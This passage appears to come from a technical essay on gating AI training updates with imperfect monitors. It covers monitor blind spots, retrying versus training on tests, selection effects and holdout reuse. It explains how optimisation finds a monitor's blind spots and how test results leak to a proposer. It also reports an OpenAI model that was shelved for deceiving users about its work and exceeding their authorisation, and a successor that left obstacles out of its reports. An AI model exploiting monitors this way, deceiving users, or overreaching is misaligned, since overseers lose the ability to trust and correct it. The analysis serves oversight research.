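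Suppose the limit is 0.05 nats, gain is proportional to real drift, and the proposer has three candidates. The monitor measures two of them correctly, at 0.04 and 0.08 nats. The third has a real drift of 0.12 nats, but the monitor reports 0.045. The gate rejects the candidate at 0.08 and accepts the other two. Of those, the mismeasured one has three times the gain, so the proposer keeps it.

Smith and Winkler described a similar effect in 2006 as the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) explains that a decision that looks best on the available data tends to perform worse than those data suggest, because the choice favours options whose errors make them look better than they are. Those errors are in the objective, whereas a gate's errors are in the constraint.

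### The angle between harm and measurement

A linear model shows how large the effect can be. Let an update be a step u of length s in weight space. Its real drift is h·u, where h is a unit vector in the harmful direction, and its measured drift is m·u, where m is a unit vector in the direction the monitor measures. If φ is the angle between h and m, real and measured drift have a correlation of cos φ over random steps. An operator who tested the monitor on such steps might find a correlation of 0.95 and trust the monitor.

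Now suppose that the training gain lies along h and the gate permits no measured drift. The harmful direction has a part of length cos φ along m, which the gate blocks, and a part of length sin φ at right angles to m, which the monitor cannot detect. The best permitted step puts its whole length into the undetected part, and its real drift is

s · sin φ.

Without the gate, the best step would go straight along h and have a real drift of s. The table shows how much of that drift remains when the monitor reads zero.

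| Correlation over random steps (cos φ) | Share of unconstrained drift that remains (sin φ) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 44% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.999 | 4.5% |

Reducing the remaining drift to 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995.

Random steps rarely reveal this problem. In a model with a million weights, a random step that scores zero spreads its length over nearly a million directions, and only one of them is the undetected part of h. With cos φ = 0.95, the typical real drift of such a step is about 0.0003s. The optimised step also scores zero, but its real drift is 0.31s, about a thousand times as large.

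Adding monitors helps to the extent that they measure different parts of the harm. If every monitor must read zero, the step has to be at right angles to all their directions, which leaves only the part of h outside their span (the set of directions that combinations of the monitors can measure). The real drift is then s√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in real drift, across random steps, that the monitors jointly explain.

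Two monitors that each correlate only 0.7 with real drift, and not at all with each other, give an R² of 0.98 and leave 14% of the harmful direction uncovered. Two monitors that each correlate 0.95 with real drift but 0.99 with each other leave 30% uncovered, only slightly better than one of them alone. Choosing directions at random barely helps in a large model. With a million weights, a thousand random monitors would typically leave 99.95% of the harmful direction uncovered.

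### Evidence from learned constraints

Engineers face the same problem when they optimise a design but can only predict whether it meets a requirement. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, studied simulations of a methane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. In each, a learned model predicted whether a design met a requirement, such as a minimum water pressure, and an optimiser searched for the best design that the model accepted. They added a safety margin using conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to set a margin that covers the model's error on a chosen share of random inputs, here 90%.

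The margin covered 89% to 94% of random inputs, as intended, but made almost no difference to the designs that the optimiser returned.

| System | Designs that failed, no margin | Designs that failed, with margin |
|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Chemical plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

In a further study of the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the returned designs. Optimisers tend to return designs near the limit, where the model might have been less accurate, so Thind and colleagues also measured coverage for random designs equally close to the limit. In almost every run, the margin covered the optimiser's designs less often than the random ones, by 12 to 70 percentage points. Most of the loss of coverage therefore seems to come from the optimiser's choice of designs.

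They also prove that coverage of random inputs does not limit how often the optimiser's choices fail. In their example, a design is a point (x, y) in a unit square, and the real requirement is x + y ≤ 1. The learned model ignores x and requires only y ≤ 1. A margin of 0.9 tightens this to y ≤ 0.1 and covers the error at 90% of random points, those with x ≤ 0.9. If the objective rewards large x and y, the optimiser returns (1, 0.1), which fails because its sum is 1.1. Raising the margin to 0.99 covers 99% of random points, but the optimiser then returns (1, 0.01), which still fails.

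A stricter margin sometimes helped in the simulations. With 99% coverage, one type of learned model covered its returned designs, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse than with 90% coverage. A neural network still fell short of the target by 3 to 23 points. These are design problems with no training updates, but a drift gate has the same structure, in which an optimiser optimises against an imperfect model of the constraint.

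### The Lagrange multiplier as a measure of pressure

The incentive to exploit a monitor's errors depends on how much gain the limit rules out. In constrained optimisation, the Lagrange multiplier λ measures this. It is the rate at which the best attainable gain rises as the limit loosens:

λ = d(best gain)/dε.

Suppose loosening the limit from 0.050 to 0.051 nats raises the best attainable gain from 2.00 to 2.03 points. The multiplier λ is then 30 points per nat. If the monitor instead understates an update's drift by 0.001 nats, the proposer can also obtain about 0.03 points more. λ is therefore also the extra gain per nat of understated drift. It is zero when the limit is slack, meaning the best update would pass even if the limit were slightly tighter.

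In the linear example with a step of length 1 and cos φ = 0.95, the best step under a limit ε on measured drift has a real drift of ε cos φ + √(1 − ε²) sin φ. The next table compares this with the average real drift of random steps that have the same measured drift.

| Limit ε | Real drift, optimised step | Average real drift, random steps | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
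| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 |

Tightening the limit reduces real drift, but by less than it reduces measured drift. Going from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts measured drift by 80% and real drift by only 46%. Tightening the limit also puts more pressure on the monitor, so the monitor's score is least informative at the strictest limits. A limit of 0.95 puts no pressure on the monitor because it permits the whole harmful step.

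An operator can estimate λ by running the same process at two limits and comparing the results. In Hoy and Celik's experiments, loosening the KL limit from 0.5 to 0.7 bits per token raised the total accuracy change by 0.355, or about 1.8 for each additional bit per token. Loosening the limit on their accuracy gate from 7% to 10% lowered the total accuracy change by 0.067. A true multiplier cannot be negative, because a looser limit still permits every update that the tighter one did. The fall probably reflects noise and training that did not find the best permitted update. Either problem would make a single estimate of λ unreliable.

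A high multiplier on the constraint indicates only a strong incentive to get past the monitor. If the monitor made no errors, the constraint would hold no matter how much gain it ruled out.

### How optimisation turns against the true goal

In the linear example, the gate turns the best step away from h and along the edge of the permitted region. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar change of direction to explain why training on a flawed reward often helps at first and then does harm.

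A policy can be represented by its occupancy measure, which records how often it encounters each situation and takes each action there. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in that space. Training on a proxy reward first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, the true reward rises as well. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it can't go straight any further, so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy fastest. That direction may lower the true reward. Each further face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

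The faces in this account are boundaries set by the environment, which limits what any policy can do. A monitor that approves or rejects training updates adds another boundary, and optimising along it carries the same risk.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for when to stop optimising the proxy. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let a be the angle by which the path has turned from the proxy's direction. If each reward direction has length 1, a unit of movement raises the proxy by cos a. In the worst case, it changes the true reward by cos(a + θ), which is negative once a + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently, once cos a is less than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop before the first move whose proxy gain per unit of distance is below sin θ.

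When θ = 30°, the threshold is 0.5. If a face turns the path by 50°, the proxy gain is 0.64 per unit, which is above the threshold, and the true reward still rises by at least 0.17. A turn of 70° reduces the proxy gain to 0.34, below the threshold. Training should then stop, because the true reward could fall by as much as 0.17.

Tests of the stopping rule used small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions, with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every fall, but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses this much because it stops as soon as any reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising.

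The guarantee also depends on θ. If the true angle is larger than the operator's estimate, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward. They also warn that approximating occupancy measures takes a lot of computation in large environments, which would make the rule hard to use on a language model.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

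The best step in the linear example is also the permitted direction closest to h. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, described the same pattern informally as the nearest unblocked strategy. When developers forbid one bad solution, the search often settles on the most similar solution that is still allowed.

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work, illustrates this with an AI system whose goal is human happiness. As the system becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for heroin, and the system switches to cocaine. They penalise every known drug, and it considers inventing a new one. Later versions would have a separate machine administer the drug, pay people to administer it, or advertise it so that people take it voluntarily. Each patch appears to work until the system can consider more options. Similarly,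 if an operator adds a new invariant after each bad update, the next update may satisfy every invariant and still do similar damage in a way that none of them checks.

The argument depends on three conditions. The system must be searching for whatever best meets some criterion, so that a close substitute for a blocked solution also scores well. The domain must contain too many possible substitutes for developers to list. And the developers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition, because a programmer who forbids the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is a substitute. The possible changes to a large model's weights clearly meet the second condition.

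Arbital recommends that AI systems operate within categories of action that people have actively approved, instead of being allowed to do anything that isn't prohibited. A training gate could follow this advice by permitting changes only to specified behaviours or components, though it would also block useful changes that nobody had anticipated.

In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees with most of the argument but doubts that developers will face the problem it describes. He thinks a design that maximises one thing and excludes bad solutions with ad hoc penalties looks so clearly doomed that reasonable people will not build it. A gated training process resembles that design, since it seeks training gain and excludes updates that fail a test. How far the objection applies probably depends on how well training gain reflects what the operator wants. If it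 does so closely, the search is less likely to favour substitutes for the excluded updates.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

In 2006, Volkswagen engineers began designing a diesel engine to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* recounts that those involved realised they could not both meet the limits and attract enough customers. In constrained optimisation terms, the multiplier on the limit was high, because even a modest relaxation would have been worth a lot to the company.

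Volkswagen's vehicles met the emissions limit only during the test. The official driving cycles were public, so the engineers' software could recognise them, and the software greatly reduced the emissions controls in ordinary driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 vehicles were involved and that they emitted up to 40 times the standard in normal use.

Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by fitting portable emissions-testing equipment to three diesel cars and driving them on routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). The standard was about 0.043 grams of NOx per kilometre. Two of the cars emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams per kilometre in the laboratory, but on the road they exceeded the standard by factors of 15 to 35 and 5 to 20 respectively.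 WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified both cars as Volkswagens.

Ferrara distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its intended one. The cars met the stated criterion, low NOx on the test cycle, but kept the test from meeting its intended one, which was to measure their emissions accurately. More laboratory tests on the same cycle would have produced the same misleading result more precisely.

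After hardware failures around 2012, engineers suspected that the low-emission mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014, the company improved the software by adding detection of the steering wheel's angle, which helped it recognise tests and spend less time in that mode. Complying with the limit had continuing drawbacks, so the company had a continuing incentive to comply only during tests.

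Unlike the linear example, the Volkswagen case involved deliberate deception by employees. In both cases, the constraint forbids a valuable gain, and what the test measures differs from what it is meant to ensure. The EPA responded in September 2015 by adding screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks.

### When a monitored constraint holds

The selection effect can be small even when a monitor is imperfect, because understating drift brings no gain if the limit is slack. Thind and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty that drew the optimiser towards a point safely inside the limit. As the penalty grew, the margin's coverage of the returned designs recovered, reaching 100% in 28 of 30 runs. A gate's limit is slack in this way if the proposer would have produced nearly the same updates without the gate. But a limit that is slack for routine updates may become binding when the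 training objective changes.

A binding constraint can also work if the monitor's errors are unrelated to the gain. The linear model gives an exact condition. Let g be a unit vector in the direction of the training gain, which may now differ from h. With measured drift held at zero, the best step has a real drift of

s · [h·g − (h·m)(m·g)] / √(1 − (m·g)²).

Suppose h·m is 0.95 and m·g is 0.5. If h·g is 0.475, the real drift is zero despite the monitor's blind spot. If h·g is 0.6, the real drift is 14% of its unconstrained maximum. If h·g is 0.4, the step moves slightly away from harm. In general, a monitor with a blind spot still works when, among updates with the same score, those with more gain do not have more real drift.

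Two simulations support the distinction between harmless and harmful errors. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) limited the probability of a bad outcome and added errors to the estimates. Random errors of up to 30% that averaged zero never led to a violation, although they made the chosen strategies less effective. Systematic underestimates caused no violations at 10%, but the violation rate was 0.7% at 30% and 33.1% at 50%. Violations began when the bias made an unacceptable strategy look acceptable.

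The other, *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), simulated an agent that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving its workspace. Errors in its estimates of the distance to each boundary made it too cautious. The dangerous failures came from an 80% error in the speed used for planning, which caused repeated violations even with exact distance measurements. A drift gate that runs the actual candidate avoids this kind of error on its anchors, but relying on it still means assuming that the candidate behaves similarly elsewhere.

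When gain and error are related, the operator needs a limit on the monitor's error. If the monitor never understates drift by more than b on any update the proposer can reach, real drift cannot exceed ε + b, however hard the proposer optimises. A b small enough to be useful is more plausible if the proposer is restricted to a region where the monitor has plenty of data.

Öztekin, Öztoprak and Birbil (2026), in *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)*, take this approach to unknown constraints in general. They fit a new local model of the constraint at each step and keep the step within the region that the nearby data span. In a simple example with two variables, the first three steps still violated the true constraint, but by shrinking amounts (0.141, 0.032 and 0.020).

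An operator can instead calibrate the monitor on the updates that optimisation selects. Thind and colleagues did this for their engineering designs by solving 300 new problems and checking whether each resulting design met the real requirement. They certified a margin only if at most 19 of the 300 designs failed, aiming to keep the true failure rate below 12%. They then tested 22 certified margins and eight rejected ones on further problems. The certified margins had failure rates of 5% or less, and the rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%.

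This kind of calibration requires a trustworthy measurement of the protected property, at least on a sample. Calibrating a single margin took 1,800 simulator checks. The guarantee covers only the same optimiser and distribution of problems, so an operator who changed the training method or the data would have to recalibrate the monitor.

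## Retrying until an update passes

When a gate rejects an update, the proposer usually makes another, and if it keeps trying, something will eventually pass. A pass on a later attempt can be as informative as a pass on the first if the proposer ignored the earlier rejections and made each candidate from scratch, but it is less informative if the proposer used those rejections to work out what would pass.

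### Discarding failures

The arithmetic is easier to follow with whole models than with single updates. Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the developer discards it and repeats the process with another idea.

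Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10% before the test. The chance is the same on the second attempt as on the twentieth, because a rejected model does not affect the next one.

The drawback is the compute used to train the discarded models. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer trains 5.6 on average to get one that does. A developer who can train only five has a 37% chance that none will pass.

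Now suppose the developer instead trains on the test, by adding a penalty to the loss when a model fails. Suppose also that every misaligned model that fails has a close neighbour in weight space that passes but is just as misaligned. Gradient descent can then remove the penalty by moving to that neighbour. If every model ends up passing, a passing model has only a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as with no test. The 50% for discarding failures follows from Bayes' rule. The 10% is less certain because it rests on a guess about gradient descent, and a penalty can change the whole course of training.

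Discarding failed updates lets a misaligned model through only if it would have passed the test anyway. Training on the test also selects for passing, but unlike discarding, it searches for the test's blind spots.

Discarding the models that fail can't make up for a weak test, though. If only 1% of models are aligned and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a model is aligned rise from 1:99 to 2:99 when it passes, which is a 2% chance. Several weak tests can add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. Suppose 80% of aligned models and 40% of misaligned models pass each of seven such tests. A model that passes all seven has a 56% chance of being aligned, but only about one model in 270 will pass them all.

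### When training on the test is better

Bayes' rule can also show when it makes sense to train on the test. In terms of odds,

odds(aligned, given a pass) = odds(aligned) × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how well the test separates aligned from misaligned models. In the first example, the base odds are 1:9 and the likelihood ratio is 9, so the odds after a pass are even.

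Training on the test tends to lower the likelihood ratio, because misaligned models get better at passing. But it may also raise the base odds, if some of the changes that improve the score also make the model more aligned. The table compares several possible outcomes.

| Use of the test | Share of all models aligned | Likelihood ratio | Share of passing models aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only to discard failures | 10% | 9 | 50% |
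| In training, with no real improvement | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| In training, with some improvement | 30% | 1.5 | 39% |
| In training, with some improvement | 30% | 3 | 56% |
| In training, with a large improvement | 60% | 1 | 60% |

In the last row, the test no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones, but the developer still gets a better model than they would by discarding failures. Training on a test can therefore be the better choice even when it makes the test less accurate.

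Which row applies depends both on whether there is a nearby misaligned model that passes and on the rest of the training loss, which also affects where the model goes. If the other loss terms are 10 units lower for the failing model than for its passing neighbour, a penalty of 1 unit for failing will make little difference, but the same penalty could be enough to move the model to that neighbour if the other terms are equal for both.

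A weak model early in training may be unable to pass a test dishonestly, so pressure to pass might give it better values that persist as it becomes more capable. The same pressure on a capable model might only teach it to hide what it would otherwise do. Asking a model whether it is aligned, for example, could therefore work better as a test early in training than late.

Some tests do harm in either role. For example, a developer might prefer models that admit to few mistakes. An aligned model that reports its minor faults may then fail, while a dishonest model that reports nothing passes. If aligned models are half as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a pass lowers the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to about 5%.

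Discarding failures makes the most sense when a model can easily pass without being aligned and the developer can make many attempts. Training on the test makes the most sense when the score is hard to raise without improving the model, or when the developer has only one attempt. In the first example, a developer with one attempt would have an 82% chance of getting a model that fails, and a failing model has only a 1.2% chance of being aligned. The experiments on training against monitors test how real models respond to such training.

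The formula also applies to a gate that judges single updates, although the base rate may be much higher. If 95% of updates leave the protected property intact and the test has the same error rates as before, 99.4% of accepted updates are harmless. In a year of hourly updates, the other 0.6% would still be about 50 false acceptances.

### Proposers that learn from failures

Few developers pick their next idea at random after an update fails. Their changes may make the next candidate more aligned, or only more likely to pass.

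Suppose that after several failures the proposer has learned to avoid whatever gave the misaligned models away, so that 60% of them now pass instead of 10%. The share of models that are aligned is still 10%, and 90% of those still pass. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the odds after a pass are

1/9 × 1.5 = 1/6.

A passing model now has about a 14% chance of being aligned, down from 50%. The share of models that pass has risen from 18% to 63%, which could easily be mistaken for progress.

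A 63% pass rate might even reflect progress. If the proposer had learned to make better models instead, and 66% of them were now aligned, the pass rate would be the same, but a passing model would have a 95% chance of being aligned. The pass rate alone can't distinguish these cases, but a second test could if the proposer had never received any results from it. With the same accuracy as the original test and independent errors, the second test would pass about 21% of the accepted models in the bad case and 86% in the good one.

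Learning from failures can also make a test more informative if the developer uses it to judge training methods instead of individual models. Suppose each idea on the list produces either only aligned models or only misaligned ones. The developer could train three models from the same idea with different random seeds and accept the idea only if all three pass. If the test's errors are independent, three passes raise the odds of alignment from 1/9 to 1/9 × 9³ = 81, or a 99% chance. But the errors may well be correlated. For example, if the idea involves training on the test's own prompts, all three models may pass because of that training even if they are misaligned.

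A gate that shrinks failed updates until they pass, like the ones Hoy and Celik tested, also makes use of failures. Suppose an update has a measured drift of 0.16 nats and a real drift of 0.64, and that both grow with the square of the update's length. Halving the length reduces them to 0.04 and 0.16. The update now passes a limit of 0.05 nats, although its real drift is more than three times the limit. Shrinking made the update less harmful, but the monitor still understates its drift by a factor of four.

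Ordinary machine-learning practice gives some reassurance about this kind of learning. Developers routinely choose settings by their scores on validation data, which they keep out of training, and models usually overfit those data much less than the training data. This reassurance weakens as a proposer reuses the same test data more often.

### Attempts that share a cause

Retrying can mislead even if the proposer learns nothing from its failures. In the calculation for discarding failures, the developer knew that 10% of ideas would work. In practice, nobody knows this figure, and it probably depends on something all the attempts share, such as how hard alignment is or how good the developer's general approach is. A failure is then evidence that the other attempts are bad too.

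Suppose it is equally likely that 30% of all attempts produce an aligned model or that only 1% do. The test has the same error rates as before. If the rate is 30%, an attempt produces an aligned model that passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and any model that passes with probability 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the rate is 1%, these probabilities are 0.009 and 0.108. The chance that a model is aligned if it passes on the first attempt is therefore

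(0.5 × 0.27 + 0.5 × 0.009) / (0.5 × 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.108) = 0.1395 / 0.224 = 62%.

Now suppose the first five models fail and the sixth passes. Five failures in a row have a probability of 0.66⁵ = 0.125 if the rate is 30% and 0.892⁵ = 0.565 if it is 1%. These figures replace the equal weights:

(0.125 × 0.27 + 0.565 × 0.009) / (0.125 × 0.34 + 0.565 × 0.108) = 38%.

The sixth model passed the same test, but the failures before it make the pessimistic hypothesis much more likely. The table extends the calculation.

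| Failures before the pass | Chance that the rate is 30%, after those failures | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 18% | 38% |
| 10 | 5% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 9% |

An operator who reports only the final pass leaves out how many attempts failed before it, which readers need to know to interpret the result. With these numbers, a pass on the third attempt gives a 53% chance of alignment, and a pass on the fourth gives 48%. A developer who wanted at least an even chance should therefore stop after three failures.

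Updates in a gated training process are likely to have even more in common than separate models do. After a rejection, the proposer starts again from the same weights, usually with the same training method and much of the same data. If the data are the problem, retrying with a different random seed nearly repeats the first attempt, and if the retry passes, chance is a likely explanation.

### Choosing the highest score

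A proposer can also make several candidates and keep the one that scores best, which favours extreme scores more than keeping the first to pass does. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether such selection makes models worse. The paper studied selecting training examples rather than updates, but its mathematical result applies to both.

Let η(s) be the probability that a candidate with score s is misaligned. Africa and Mani prove that if η never falls as the score rises, the best-scoring of k random candidates is at least as likely to be misaligned as a single random candidate, and its probability of being misaligned never falls as k grows. Both results reverse if η never rises with the score.

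Suppose half of all candidates score high, and 60% of the high-scoring candidates and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A random candidate is misaligned 50% of the time. The highest-scoring of four candidates has a high score unless all four score low, so it is misaligned about 59% of the time. If both groups were 50% misaligned, η would be flat, and choosing the best of any number of candidates would leave the rate at 50%.

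The experiments concerned consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself across different samples or versions of a prompt and needs few human labels. Africa and Mani began by fine-tuning open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to have one of four faults:

- reward hacking
- emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, leads to broader misbehaviour
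- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to a mathematics problem
- spurious correlations, such as judging a restaurant review by whether it mentions "ambiance".

They then applied seven consistency methods to the resulting 108 models and measured how often each fault appeared before and after. In five of the methods, the model trained on new answers it had generated. One of these, self-confidence, drew three answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest average log-probability under the model.

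| Fault | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Spurious correlations | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

The size of the effects varied a lot between runs, so the direction of change is more reliable than the averages.

Selection did not explain most of these changes. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates from 1 to 16, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned reward hacking. A single candidate, which involves no selection, worked best or nearly best. It reduced reward hacking by 17 percentage points under self-confidence and by 22 when the model graded its own answers.

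They also sorted candidates into ten bands by score and measured η in each. The curves were mostly flat, varying by less than 10 percentage points. In one example, the share of misaligned answers ranged from 47% to 56%, a difference of only about 1.4 times in the odds. The exception was reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where η did vary with the score and selection had the effect the theorem predicts.

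Africa and Mani think the main cause was a shift in the overall distribution of answers, though they acknowledge that they have no complete causal explanation. The training answers differed as a group from what the model would normally produce, so training on them changed the model whichever candidate the method chose. Replacing some of them with answers from the original 8-billion-parameter model, which had not yet learned reward hacking, reduced the fault further, but using answers from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model made the results worse.

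Sycophancy may be different. In a control that trained models on one answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection, reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, but sycophancy barely changed (−0.7 points). Sycophancy rose by 4.2 points under self-confidence and by 7.8 under self-refinement, in which the model revises a draft. The paper attributes the increase to selection and scoring, but self-refinement doesn't choose between candidates, so its larger increase must have come from something else, perhaps the revision itself.

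The better evidence comes from multi-view consistency, a method that works much like a gate. It keeps an answer only if the model gives an equivalent one when asked to reason step by step or to use a structured format. Sycophancy was significantly higher with this method than in the control. Sycophantic answers tended to follow a fixed pattern of validation and praise, so they would often pass such a check, whereas reward hacks varied much more. Filtering for agreement can therefore favour consistent faults.

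If the η curve is flat, a gate that selects for the score will do little harm but also little good, because the score barely distinguishes good candidates from bad ones. An operator could check this by sorting past updates into bands by measured drift and testing the protected property directly on a sample from each band.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer can reject a model and still build the next one from part of it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, about a month before the planned release. In internal tests, it had been more deceptive than earlier models about what it had done and had sometimes gone beyond what the user had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

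According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems and apply reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that OpenAI hopes to reuse the base model.

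A successor built this way is not an independent attempt, because it would inherit any fault in the base model and its new training would target behaviour that had already failed a test. If the new rewards closely resembled the test, a later pass would be weaker evidence than a pass by a model trained without those rewards. Still, keeping the base model may be sensible, since training another would be expensive and would not help if the fault came from later reinforcement learning.

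The fault also seems to have come with a benefit, since GPT-6.1 Astra was less likely to stop before finishing a task ("model laziness"). Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respect for limits. If developers select for persistence among models that pass, they may favour those whose overreach the tests miss.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it shelved the previous version. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not identify the base model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short.

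GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores may therefore mean alignment has worsened, since he expects the tests to become more misleading over time. A model that recognises tests can lower the likelihood ratio without changing the pass rate. These findings compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show how much it improved on the rejected GPT-6.1 Astra or whether any of that version's faults carried over.

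## Judging many updates with the same monitor

A gate that judges a long series of updates on the same anchors has two separate problems. First, the more bad updates it judges, the more likely it is that at least one will pass by chance. Second, each decision leaks information that can help the proposer work out which updates suit these particular anchors.

If a monitor wrongly accepts 5% of bad updates and a proposer submits 100 of them, the chance that at least one passes by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The operator can reduce that chance to about 5% by tightening the test so that it wrongly accepts only 0.05% of bad updates. Both figures assume a constant error rate. A proposer that learns from earlier decisions is a harder problem because it raises that rate.

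### How much the decisions leak

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how to bound the leak by counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose a candidate gets a score between 0 and 1 on each anchor, such as 1 if it complies with a dangerous request and 0 if it refuses. The gate averages these scores over n anchors, which the operator drew independently from the requests that matter. If the candidate does not depend on the anchors, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that this average differs from the true one by more than t:

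P(error > t) ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

With 1,000 anchors, the error is at most 0.043 with 95% probability.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With 100 candidates chosen in advance, the right-hand side of the single-candidate inequality becomes 100 times as large, but the 95% limit on the error rises only to 0.064.

Now suppose the proposer is deterministic and learns whether each candidate passed. Its opening candidate is fixed. The next depends on one decision, so there are two possibilities, and the one after that depends on two decisions, so there are four. Over k decisions, the number of possible candidates is

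1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1.

The anchors affect which of these candidates the proposer submits, but they don't affect the list itself. The union bound therefore applies to the whole list. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on every candidate is at most

√[(k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)].

With 1,000 anchors and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.19 after 100 decisions. A model that complies with 20% of dangerous requests could then appear to comply with only 1%.

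| Decisions | Error limit, candidates chosen in advance | Error limit, candidates that depend on earlier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.064 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.073 | 0.59 |

After about 2,880 decisions, the limit reaches 1 and so rules nothing out. A model that updates every hour would reach that number in 120 days. Keeping the error within 0.043 over 100 decisions would take about 20,000 anchors.

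The same bound holds for a proposer that makes random choices, as long as those choices are independent of the anchors. But more detailed answers leak more information about the anchors. A gate like Ariq and Shahid's, which either rejects an update or picks one of twenty step sizes, has 21 possible answers instead of two. This raises the bound after 100 decisions from 0.19 to 0.39.

Decisions leak less information about the hidden data when nearly all of them are the same. Dwork and colleagues rely on this in SparseValidate, an algorithm that answers yes-or-no questions about hidden data and stops after a set number of failures. If at most five of 100 decisions are rejections, there are about 1.3 billion possible candidates instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the limit falls from 0.19 to 0.11.

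### An attack on a leaderboard

A simple attack can make the error grow in proportion to √(k/n), as fast as the bound allows. Blum and Hardt (2015) devised it in *The Ladder* for machine-learning competitions, in which entrants predict hidden labels and a public leaderboard shows their scores. The attacker submits k random lists of yes-or-no labels, keeps those that get at least half the labels right, and chooses each label in the final entry by a majority vote of the lists kept.

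Each list the attacker keeps matches slightly more than half of the leaderboard's labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 100 random lists for 1,000 hidden labels would produce an entry that gets about 57% of them right. It would still get only 50% right on new data. The attacker trains no model and uses only one bit of each score.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard. When they used the scoring method of the competition platform Kaggle, the leaderboard became strongly biased in the attacker's favour, while the entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. A training process could do something similar by accident if it tried many small random changes and merged all those that improved the monitor's score.

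### The reusable holdout

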